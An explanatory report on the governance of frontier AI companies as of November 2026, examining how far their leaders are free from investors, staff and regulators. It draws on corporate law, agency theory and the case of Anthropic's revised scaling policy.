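# How Free Are the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies from Investors, Staff and Regulators?

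## Who runs a frontier AI company and who can constrain them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Some laws define the category by how much computing power is used to train a model. Everyday usage is looser. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), for example, uses "frontier AI" for the cutting-edge systems that OpenAI and Anthropic compete over.

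In November 2026 the main American-owned developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021 because they worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. One of them, Dario Amodei, is Anthropic's chief executive. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, is run by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became an AI developer in 2026 when Musk combined it with his AI company xAI, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train advanced models, but under different company law and a different government.

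In each company a few people decide what to train, which safeguards to apply and when to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that at OpenAI an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, but Altman or a designated stand-in makes the final judgment on whether it is safe enough. A committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can still halt the release. Anthropic's process is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for release decisions to go to the board.

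### Executives, directors and shareholders

Shareholders have a claim on the company's value and usually a vote. They elect a board of directors, which approves the largest decisions and appoints the chief executive. The chief executive picks most of the other senior executives and runs the company with them from day to day. In this report, "leadership" means the chief executive, the founders and the senior executives who set the company's course. The report treats the board as separate from the leadership unless those people control it.

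A majority of directors can normally remove the chief executive at any time. Shareholders usually cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, but they can elect directors who will. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate-law professor at Harvard, told Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, that the board makes the decision and a controlling shareholder relies on the power to replace the board. The independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors likewise has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and would have to work through those directors.

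At SpaceX, only the holders of class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk owns about 94% of those shares and controls roughly 85% of all votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, so no one can remove him from either post without his consent.

A right to elect directors also gives its holder little control until it is used. In early October 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three. loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. He therefore had the deciding vote whenever the three directors chosen by the trust disagreed with the three chosen by other shareholders.

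Stock exchanges normally require the companies they list to have a majority of independent directors, people without close ties to the company or its executives. "Controlled companies", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, are exempt. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* that SpaceX claimed this status, so the only independence rule it must still meet is to have an independent audit committee. Insiders form a board majority at 3% to 4% of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, so a SpaceX board with an insider majority would be rare.

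Meta is a controlled company too, because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, but most of its directors are independent. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee. A company can therefore be labelled "controlled" whether or not the person or body that controls it also runs it.

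### What the law asks of directors

Directors owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company and not for their own or a friend's gain.

The law also helps determine what counts as the company's good. According to *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), the norm in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is that financial returns to shareholders should prevail when safety and profit conflict. In practice, directors have far more room, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess decisions made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore defend delaying a model for safety's sake as good for the company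 in the long run, but the same rule also protects a board that rushes the model out.

The duty of loyalty is a stronger constraint, as Musk found at Tesla, his car company. A shareholder with nine shares sued over his $56 billion pay package, and in 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled it, ruling that the board that awarded it had lacked independence. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, by which time Musk had moved Tesla's legal home to Texas.

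SpaceX is also a Texas corporation, and it has made such a suit much harder. Mint reports that the company uses a Texas rule barring lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and that it requires investors to go to arbitration instead of joining a class action. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought for its listing, 3% is more than $50 billion. A legal duty to shareholders does little to constrain a company's leaders if almost no shareholder can enforce it. Leaders also have some say in which state's law applies to them.

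OpenAI and Anthropic have a different legal form, the public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has warned investors that it may delay or give up business opportunities for that purpose, even if this lowers the near-term value of their shares.

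The public benefit corporation form protects directors who give up profit, but it does little to make them do so. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the company's public purpose. In Delaware only shareholders can, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company could use the public interest as a pretext and that the law would do little to stop it. Directors who must balance three interests can also justify more decisions than directors who must serve one, so the form gives whoever controls the board more freedom, whether they prefer caution or speed.

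For this reason McDonnell and Rozenshtein put more weight on who chooses the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given that power, wholly or in part, to a body that is supposed to put the mission first. A mission guardian is a director or trustee with the power to place a stated public purpose above investors' returns. The idea has precedents, notably in Denmark, where charitable foundations own many ordinary businesses. Most studies find that these businesses do about as well financially as their peers, often with somewhat less risk. But McDonnell and Rozenshtein also point out that a board no shareholder can replace is hard to correct if it strays from its mission.

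### The five companies compared

The table gives the position on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic (2026) had set the price at $83 a share the evening before. The information on Anthropic's legal form comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX's entry is based on the preliminary version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from May. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that it does not plan to go public until 2027.

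| Company | Legal form | Listed or private | Who formally elects the directors | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Private | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | Stokel-Walker; Hürriyet Daily News |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Listed since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands | Stokel-Walker; Anthropic |
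| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet | Alphabet is listed | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; Google's founders received extra votes before its listing | Mint |
| Meta | Ordinary business corporation | Listed since 2012 | Shareholders, with a majority of votes in Zuckerberg's hands | Wang and Binnie; Dastin and colleagues |
| SpaceX with xAI | Texas business corporation | Listed since June 2026 | Class B shareholders elect a majority and all shareholders elect the rest; Musk has the votes to decide both | SpaceX; WGCU |

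In some rows, formal rights overstate the separation between those who run the company and those who can constrain them. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, so to a large extent they elect themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". At Anthropic, in contrast, the seven founders decide together how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, with one vote each, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs support from his co-founders, while Musk and Zuckerberg don't need anyone else's votes.

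Google DeepMind fits the table badly because it is part of a larger company. It was independent until Google bought it in 2014, and its leaders are now employees of the parent group. Its money comes from the parent's budget, and no outside investor votes on who heads the laboratory. Google's management can replace its head or redirect its work without a shareholder vote. Assessing DeepMind therefore means asking both how much freedom the parent company gives the laboratory's leaders and how much investors, staff and regulators give the parent's leaders. Meta's and SpaceX's AI teams are also part of larger businesses, but the founder who controls each parent sets the course for AI himself.

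### Investors, staff and regulators

Outside the leadership, three groups hold power over a company's course. Each is a constituency, and each has its own lever.

Investors' votes are often weak, as the table shows, but companies find it harder to do without their money. SpaceX's spending on AI facilities and equipment rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025, CNA reports. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.42 billion, but SpaceX as a whole made a loss. Musk could be sure of winning every shareholder vote and still need outside capital, and SpaceX's listing in June raised about $75 billion. Anthropic's share sale and the private placements planned alongside it came to more than $107 billion. Some of that money was to come from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so an investor can also be a rival or a supplier.

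American company law gives staff no seats on the board, but they can refuse work, leave, or tell outsiders what they know. Few people can train a frontier model, and those who leave can join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. Pressure from staff and investors helped bring Altman back five days after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. Many of the employees involved owned valuable OpenAI shares, so they also had an investor's reasons to act. This makes it hard to say how much each group contributed to his return.

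"Regulators" here means every public body with legal or practical power over a company: legislatures, attorneys general, courts and government customers. They can use law, contracts and coercion. A legislature can pass a statute on AI, and a court can cancel a pay award. An attorney general can negotiate over a company's structure, as California's did before OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, and the resulting agreement preserved the foundation's power over the board. A government can also buy a company's products or stop buying them. If a company resists, the state can compel it to obey with fines and orders.

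Investors, staff and regulators can each make some choices difficult or impossible for the leaders of a frontier AI company, but none of the three runs it. Investors do not usually choose which model to train, staff do not set the budget, and regulators rarely see a decision before the leaders have made it. The three groups also often want different things. Investors may press for a quick release that some staff oppose, while a government may want to delay the model or have it for itself. Leaders might then be free because no group is strong enough to dictate to them, or they might be constrained by all three. When can the leaders act independently, and does a rough balance of power among the three groups allow this?

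## What autonomy means and what counts as leaders' own interests

Autonomy is the leaders' ability to choose a course and keep to it when investors, staff or regulators want a different one. If a chief executive releases a model that all three groups wanted released, the release alone does not show whether the chief executive could have acted against their wishes.

Autonomy is also relative to a particular group and decision. Suppose a company's engineers want to hold a model back and its investors want it on sale. If the leaders release it because the investors have threatened to withhold money, they have overruled the staff but obeyed the investors, so they have not acted independently.

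Leaders therefore acted autonomously only if at least one constituency wanted a different course at the time, the leaders chose theirs without taking orders from another constituency, and they kept to it once they felt the opposition. The case for autonomy is stronger if the opponents had real means of resisting. For example, leaders who ignore a threat by most of their researchers to resign show more autonomy than leaders who ignore a petition.

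### Votes, discretion, tenure and persuasion

Voting control is an imperfect measure of a leader's freedom, because leaders can have either without the other. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means defined control as the actual power to choose the board. They judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, and that these manager-controlled companies held 58% of the combined wealth of the 200. The managers usually owned few shares, but the rest were spread among so many small shareholders that nobody could organise against them. Musk, by contrast, has the votes at SpaceX but still needs outside capital.

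Day-to-day discretion is wider than autonomy. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the idea of managerial discretion in 1987 to settle a dispute between scholars who thought that executives shape their companies and scholars who thought that circumstances do. Their answer was that it depends on how much latitude the executive has, and they traced this latitude to three sources:

- the industry, where fast growth and products that differ from one another widen it, and regulation or powerful outsiders narrow it;
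- the company, where size, age, a strong culture and heavy fixed investment narrow it;
- the executive, who cannot choose an option that he or she has never thought of.

A 1990 follow-up study of 100 companies found that top managers' tenure was more closely related to strategy and performance in industries where managers have a lot of discretion, such as computers, than in those where they have little, such as gas distribution. Frontier AI resembles the computer industry in its growth and unsettled rules, but its need for capital tends to limit leaders' discretion.

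Hambrick and Finkelstein held that executives are constrained when powerful parties will not accept an action. A leader's zone of discretion is therefore the set of decisions that no one with the power to overturn them will overturn. Many of these decisions are uncontested. Investors, for example, rarely care which research team gets a batch of chips first, so a chief executive who decides this alone has discretion but has not shown autonomy.

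A leader who is entrenched, or hard to remove, is not necessarily free to decide what the company does. An entrenched chief executive may still give way to avoid losing a contract, a court case or a hundred researchers. Other leaders keep their posts for years by giving every group what it asks for. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 showed that staff and investors wanted him in office, but not that he could have defied them.

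Persuasion is the hardest of these to separate from autonomy. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger faced the same difficulty in *On the Autonomy of the Democratic State* (1981), which asks whether officials in a democracy act on their own preferences or on society's. In his three cases, officials act against the wishes of powerful groups, change those wishes and then act, or happen to share them. In a company, these cases can be called defiance, persuasion and agreement.

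Nordlinger counted all three as autonomy, because in each of them officials do what they prefer. This test is too generous, since only defiance clearly shows autonomy. When leaders and investors agree, the outcome is the same as if the investors had dictated it. Persuasion is ambiguous, because investors keep the final say if leaders win them over with an honest argument, but may lose it if leaders control what investors know.

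Open defiance is also rare, but its absence is weak evidence of how much autonomy leaders have. Leaders do not start fights they expect to lose, and investors or regulators may not object when they expect to lose, so the leaders of a company without open conflict may have a lot of freedom or very little.

### Money, office, power and the mission

Outsiders have different reasons to worry about leaders' freedom depending on what leaders use it for. Leaders' "own interests" cover what they want for themselves (money, keeping their position, and power over other people) and their personal view of the company's mission.

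Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) explains why managers who own a smaller share of a company have more reason to spend its money on themselves. When a manager with 2% of the shares spends company money on something that she enjoys but that adds nothing to the company's value, each dollar costs her two cents and the other shareholders 98 cents. She will keep spending until another dollar brings her only two cents' worth of enjoyment, while a sole owner would stop once another dollar brings her only a dollar's worth. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting loss, together with the cost of monitoring managers and reassuring investors, agency costs. They added that investors foresee the problem and pay less for the shares, so a founder who sells stock has a reason to accept limits on such spending.

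A chief executive bears only part of the loss when she puts a principle ahead of the company's value, just as she does when she buys a private jet with company money. If a safety delay lowers the company's value by $1 billion, a chief executive with 2% of the shares loses $20 million and the other shareholders lose $980 million. A larger stake brings her interests closer to the investors', but that doesn't reassure staff or regulators who think investors want to move too fast.

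Staying in charge is a separate interest, because leaders will sometimes give up financial gains for it. A founder may accept a lower share price in return for extra votes, or abandon a profitable plan that would anger the board. The wish to stay can make leaders cautious, or defiant if they fear that a concession will look weak.

Few leaders admit to wanting power over others, so observers have little direct evidence of it. OpenAI's founders faced this problem in 2017 while negotiating a new structure for the organization. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever replied by email that they shared the fear, and so thought it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator" (quoted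 in Hall 2026, *The Enlightened Absolutists*).

Brockman and Sutskever objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose, when they could build another that would not. They did not claim that he wanted to be one. In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They had worked closely with both men and could not judge their motives with confidence, so outsiders should expect to do worse.

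A personal view of the mission differs from the other interests because a leader may sacrifice money or office for it. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended something close to it in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that an entrepreneur may believe a plan will earn unusually high returns but be unable to prove it to investors, who might stop it too early. Control lets the entrepreneur carry out the plan. Henry Ford, one of their examples, fell out with the backers of his early car ventures before he gained control of the Ford Motor Company. If the entrepreneur turns out to be right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings, so a leader who overrules investors may benefit them.

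The argument that founders' freedom is good for investors covers only part of what the leaders of AI companies mean by a mission. Ford's shareholders could see whether the cars sold, but a leader who delays or hurries a model's release for humanity's sake may produce a benefit that never reaches shareholders and that nobody can measure. The argument also doesn't settle whether founders' freedom is good for anyone other than investors.

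Pursuing the mission can also lead to exactly the choices a profit-seeker would make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it, and that a careful company can draw its rivals into a "Race to the Top" by competing for recruits and customers on safety. He says this works better for the company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view commercial success serves the mission, so a decision to build a stronger model doesn't show whether money or conviction drove it. Decisions that sacrifice commercial advantage are more informative. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he is judging his own record.

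Leaders' "own interests" include a sincere concern for humanity, because the term refers to whose judgement prevails, not to whether leaders are selfish. Leaders who cannot be overruled impose their aims on everyone else, even when those aims are admirable.

### The charge of enlightened absolutism

Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy who has helped Meta design oversight of its content moderation, makes this charge against Anthropic. In early 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Hall finds the document thoughtful but says it is "enlightened absolutism, written down" and not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it whenever it likes.

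Hall draws a comparison with Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture. Frederick's values did not bind his successors, and Napoleon later broke the Prussian state within weeks. Hall concludes from this and other cases that a real constitution must divide power, give the powerful a reason to comply even when they would rather not, and outlast the people who wrote it. He proposes that Anthropic accept an outside board with some power over releases.

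The best reply is that a company's leaders are more constrained than a king. Claude's constitution governs a product, while Anthropic's leaders answer to a board, a trust, courts and customers, and their staff can leave for a rival in a way that Frederick's subjects could not. Hall anticipates part of this reply, arguing that AI may become so capable that its owners can outthink regulators and outmanoeuvre competitors, at which point the ordinary checks would stop working. The strength of the comparison depends partly on whether the reader accepts this forecast, and anyone who does has reason to want the limits in place early.

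Defenders of leaders' freedom also argue that binding a company in advance can backfire. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that AI changes quickly. A commitment that looked wise when a company made it can later force it to spend effort on the wrong safeguards, or tempt staff to satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. This is a serious argument for flexible rules, but it does not establish that a company's leaders should be the ones to revise them, since an outside body could also do so. Hall and Karnofsky disagree less about how rigid the rules should be than about whether a company's own leaders should have the last word on when its promises no longer apply.

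### A hard case: the pledge Anthropic dropped

Karnofsky was defending a change Anthropic had just made to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. In the original version, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that contains no such general promise.

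Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development and release as needed if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The company also promises to delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition is met.

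The old pledge also had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that since the second version of the policy Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy replaces strict requirements that the company might relax with looser ones that it might tighten.

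Investors, staff and regulators had no direct vote on the change. Anthropic lets its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the company's trust. The company has amended the policy often, listing three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. The procedure does not show whose wishes the change served.

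Investor pressure may have played a part, because the pledge was about to become expensive to keep. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point, and he saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down just as much. Few investors would welcome such a delay. In 2024, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that the need for capital might push Anthropic's board into compromises.

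However, none of these accounts identifies an investor who asked for the change. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors at the time of TIME's report, held no voting shares. Investors might not have needed to ask, since leaders can foresee how a pause would affect the next funding round. The leaders also own stock. One commenter, replying to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the fortunes that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to make from a share sale. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. If the decision was made for money, it could have been for the investors' gain, the leaders' own, or both. If it was for both, Nordlinger's term for it would be agreement.

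Anthropic's official explanation, given in its new policy, is that a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. The leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar doubts about slowing down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real.

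Competition gave Anthropic's leaders a reason to act in February, but it did not force them to, and they chose the timing and the remedy. The company concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and used the exit when a competitor made that necessary. Karnofsky considered this and decided against it, partly because he expected that a company that used its exit would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that safety promises lapse when inconvenient.

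This supports the view that the decision was the leaders' own judgement. Karnofsky writes that he had been pressing for the change for about a year and that it came mainly from flaws in the old design. One flaw was that declaring a model dangerous would have triggered a pause, so people at the company felt enormous pressure to conclude that it was not. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives further reasons, including tests that could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation. People with a stake in the decision wrote both the announcement and Karnofsky's post to defend it.

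Critics largely agree about who made the decision but judge it more harshly. One LessWrong commenter argues that the pledge had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. Another says the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. A third says Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he helped remove.

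Futurism suggests the government as another influence. Pentagon officials were reportedly threatening to end a $200 million contract with Anthropic. The timing is suggestive, but the dispute was over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not over pauses in training. Karnofsky also says he began arguing for the change about a year earlier, which was before Anthropic signed the contract.

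Documents could narrow the possibilities. Dated drafts and memos would show whether the leaders opposed pausing alone before money or competition became pressing. Part of that record exists for Karnofsky, who wrote before joining Anthropic that safety commitments should include ways out. His critics, however, quote other passages in which he spoke favorably of conditional pauses. Board minutes and correspondence with investors would show whether anyone made funding depend on the change. Evidence of staff opposition would also help. Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of discussion inside the company about whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments, but he doesn't say how many people objected or what they were prepared to do.

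Later conduct is also evidence, especially when the pressures change. If rivals were the real reason, Anthropic should keep its promise to accept delays once its competitors adopt strong safeguards. If it kept finding that the conditions for a delay had not been met, its explanation would look like a pretext. Anthropic has kept at least one of the softer promises that replaced the pledge. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. That shows some commitment to the mission, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require a pause.

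On the evidence so far, the best explanation for the February decision is the leaders' own judgement, with competition as their main reason. Investor pressure is plausible but undocumented. The decision does not prove that the leaders are autonomous from investors, because investors probably wanted the same thing. The leaders defied people who had relied on the pledge, but those people had no way to enforce it. Williams and Freund, who are independent of Anthropic, say they reacted rather negatively at first but came to see the change more favourably as they studied it.

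Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 comes closer to testing its leaders' autonomy. On the 30th, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No pledge required this, and new shareholders had an obvious interest in sales. But the pause covered only general release, and in his essay that month Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The political setting had also changed since February, with a White House accord now encouraging outside evaluators across the industry. Whether the pause counts as defiance depends on whether investors object, what they do about it, and how long Anthropic holds out.

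## Does a balance among investors, staff and regulators set leaders free?

The argument that a balance of power frees a company's leaders has five steps:

- Investors, staff and regulators want different things.
- No single group can dictate the company's course.
- Groups must therefore act together to overturn a decision or remove the leaders.
- They cannot agree on an alternative.
- The leaders therefore choose the course themselves.

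If the argument is right, leaders who take orders from one dominant investor would become freer once staff or regulators grew strong enough to resist that investor. Strengthening the weakest group to restrain the leaders could therefore give the leaders more freedom.

### Rulers between equal classes

The argument began as a theory of the state. Friedrich Engels, in *Origins of the Family, Private Property, and the State* (1884), held that a state normally serves the richest class. He allowed for exceptional periods when "the warring classes are so nearly equal in forces" that the state, which appears to mediate between them, gains some independence from both. His examples were the absolute monarchies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which balanced nobles against the bourgeoisie, and the empires of the two Napoleons, who played the bourgeoisie and the workers off against each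 other. He added Bismarck's Germany, where he thought the state was independent of capitalists and workers but served the landowning Junkers at the expense of both.

Karl Marx had written about the second of those Napoleons three decades earlier. French voters elected Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, as president in December 1848, and he seized full power in December 1851. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Marx wrote that the French state seemed to have made itself completely independent only under this ruler. But he described the classes as equally powerless, not equally strong. Bonaparte also had his own resources, including half a million officials and about as many soldiers.

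Bonaparte also had a base of support. Marx thought he represented the small peasants, the most numerous class in France. They lived on separate plots with poor communications, so they could not organise and needed someone to represent them. They could put a ruler in office but not instruct him. The scattered shareholders in Berle and Means's study were in a similar position.

Marx also described a drawback of Bonaparte's position between the classes, which was that he could not give to one without taking from another. To please business, for example, he granted railway concessions, but nobody would put up the capital, so he had to make the Bank of France lend against railway shares. Marx thought that favouring and humiliating each class in turn would set all of them against Bonaparte. Yet Bonaparte ruled until 1870, and he fell because Prussia defeated him in war, not because the French classes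 had united.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel turned the idea into a general theory in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), which analysed the *tertius gaudens*, the third party who gains from a conflict between two others. After the Norman conquest of England, for instance, the king's English and Norman subjects had different legal traditions and could not agree on common rights to assert against him. Royal power declined as the two peoples merged. Simmel concluded that the third party loses the advantage as soon as the other two unite.

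Rivals may not have to unite to stop a third party from exploiting their rivalry. Simmel describes English trades, such as shipbuilders and carpenters, that fought over which of them was entitled to a particular job. Employers could push wages down by threatening to give one trade's work to another. The proposed remedy was to fix a wage for each kind of work, whoever did it. The trades would still be rivals, but employers could no longer use that to cut pay. By the same logic, investors and staff who disagree about most things could still limit an AI company's leaders if they agreed in advance on the tests a model must pass before release.

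In *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* (1896), Simmel had also argued that whether a subordinate benefits from having two masters depends on how much power he has of his own. A wholly dependent subordinate suffers when his masters quarrel, because each demands his full service and blames him for what the other made him do. This often happens to a small state between two powerful neighbours. A subordinate with some power of his own can gain. Medieval vassals could hold land from several lords, which made them more secure against each one, while unfree men had a single master.

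On Simmel's account, a balance increases the independence that the person in the middle already has. A chief executive with voting control, cash in the bank or scarce knowledge may benefit from a quarrel between investors and staff, but one who has none of these may have to carry out contradictory orders and take the blame.

### Several principals and one agent

In economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, who usually cannot see everything the agent does. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extended this idea to an agent whose choices affect several principals with conflicting wishes. Sometimes the principals choose to share an agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In other cases the agent already has the right to make a decision that affects them all, as a firm does when several levels of government tax and regulate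 it. The leaders of an AI company are in both positions, since investors chose to entrust them with money but regulators did not choose them.

In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals see results but not what the agent did to produce them. Each principal separately announces how much it will pay or charge the agent for each result, and the agent responds only to the total. A principal can therefore offset the other offers and make the total match the scheme it prefers. In equilibrium, no principal wants to change the total.

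One finding is that the principals together pay the least that would induce the agent to do whatever it ends up doing, so their division does not in itself earn the agent a larger reward. Another is that their lack of coordination does further harm only where the agent's hidden conduct would have caused losses even if they had acted together. These findings suggest that an agent with divided principals has more to gain from conduct they cannot observe than from their division.

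The model fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that every principal can reward or penalise the agent for each result, which is truer of a regulator that can impose fines than of an engineer. It also lets any principal set terms so harsh that the agent refuses to take part, so each principal has something close to a stop right, the power to halt a project alone. Bernheim and Whinston treat a listed company's shareholders as one principal even when they disagree, because company procedures produce a collective decision on managers' pay. Investors, staff and regulators have no such shared procedure.

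Opposing incentives can also cancel out. If investors promise a chief executive $10 million for releasing a model this year and a regulator threatens her with a $10 million fine for the same release, the money gives her no reason to choose either way, and she can follow her own judgement. According to *Incentives in Common Agency*, current economic theory treats principals' differing views as a major obstacle to giving an agent strong incentives. The paper proposes monitoring that depends on results, which under some conditions would lead the principals to coordinate their rewards.

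Weak incentives do not guarantee much freedom, though. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) describes public utilities whose commercial users want them to run efficiently and cover their costs, while politicians want cheap service for the poor. Many utilities in developing countries lose money and still fail to provide a reliable service, and the article attributes this to the number of principals they answer to. Their managers may escape close control by any one group without being able to carry out a plan of their own.

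*Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott, 1996) applies similar reasoning to government agencies. It models an agency whose policies the president and Congress can change only if enough of them agree on a replacement. The agency can adopt any policy that they would not agree to replace, and it usually has more room when the politicians want very different things. In this model, an agency may therefore be autonomous on one issue and have no choice on another, depending on who wants what and whose consent a change requires.

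Having more overseers can also weaken their combined power. PoliSciData's *Congress Oversight vs White House Influence on Agencies* summarises a study, based on a survey of American federal executives, which found that oversight by more congressional committees weakens the collective power of Congress. A seat on such a committee may still help individual members at elections. The weakening may be partly because monitoring takes resources and everyone shares its benefits, so each overseer has a reason to leave the work to the others.

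### Answering to everyone

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made a related argument in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) against stakeholder governance, the view that companies should serve staff, customers and communities as well as shareholders. They wrote that a manager who must serve two masters answers to neither, because he can respond to a demand from one by appealing to the interests of the other.

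The economist Jean Tirole developed the point in *Corporate Governance* (2001), arguing that managers with a duty to many groups can justify almost anything as good for one of them. An empire-builder can defend an expensive takeover by pointing to the jobs it saves, and a manager who buys supplies from his brother-in-law can praise the brother-in-law's environmental record. Tirole added that no measure of stakeholders' welfare is comparable to the share price, so a company cannot easily tie managers' pay to that welfare. Letting several groups share control would avoid some of these problems but could lead to deadlock.

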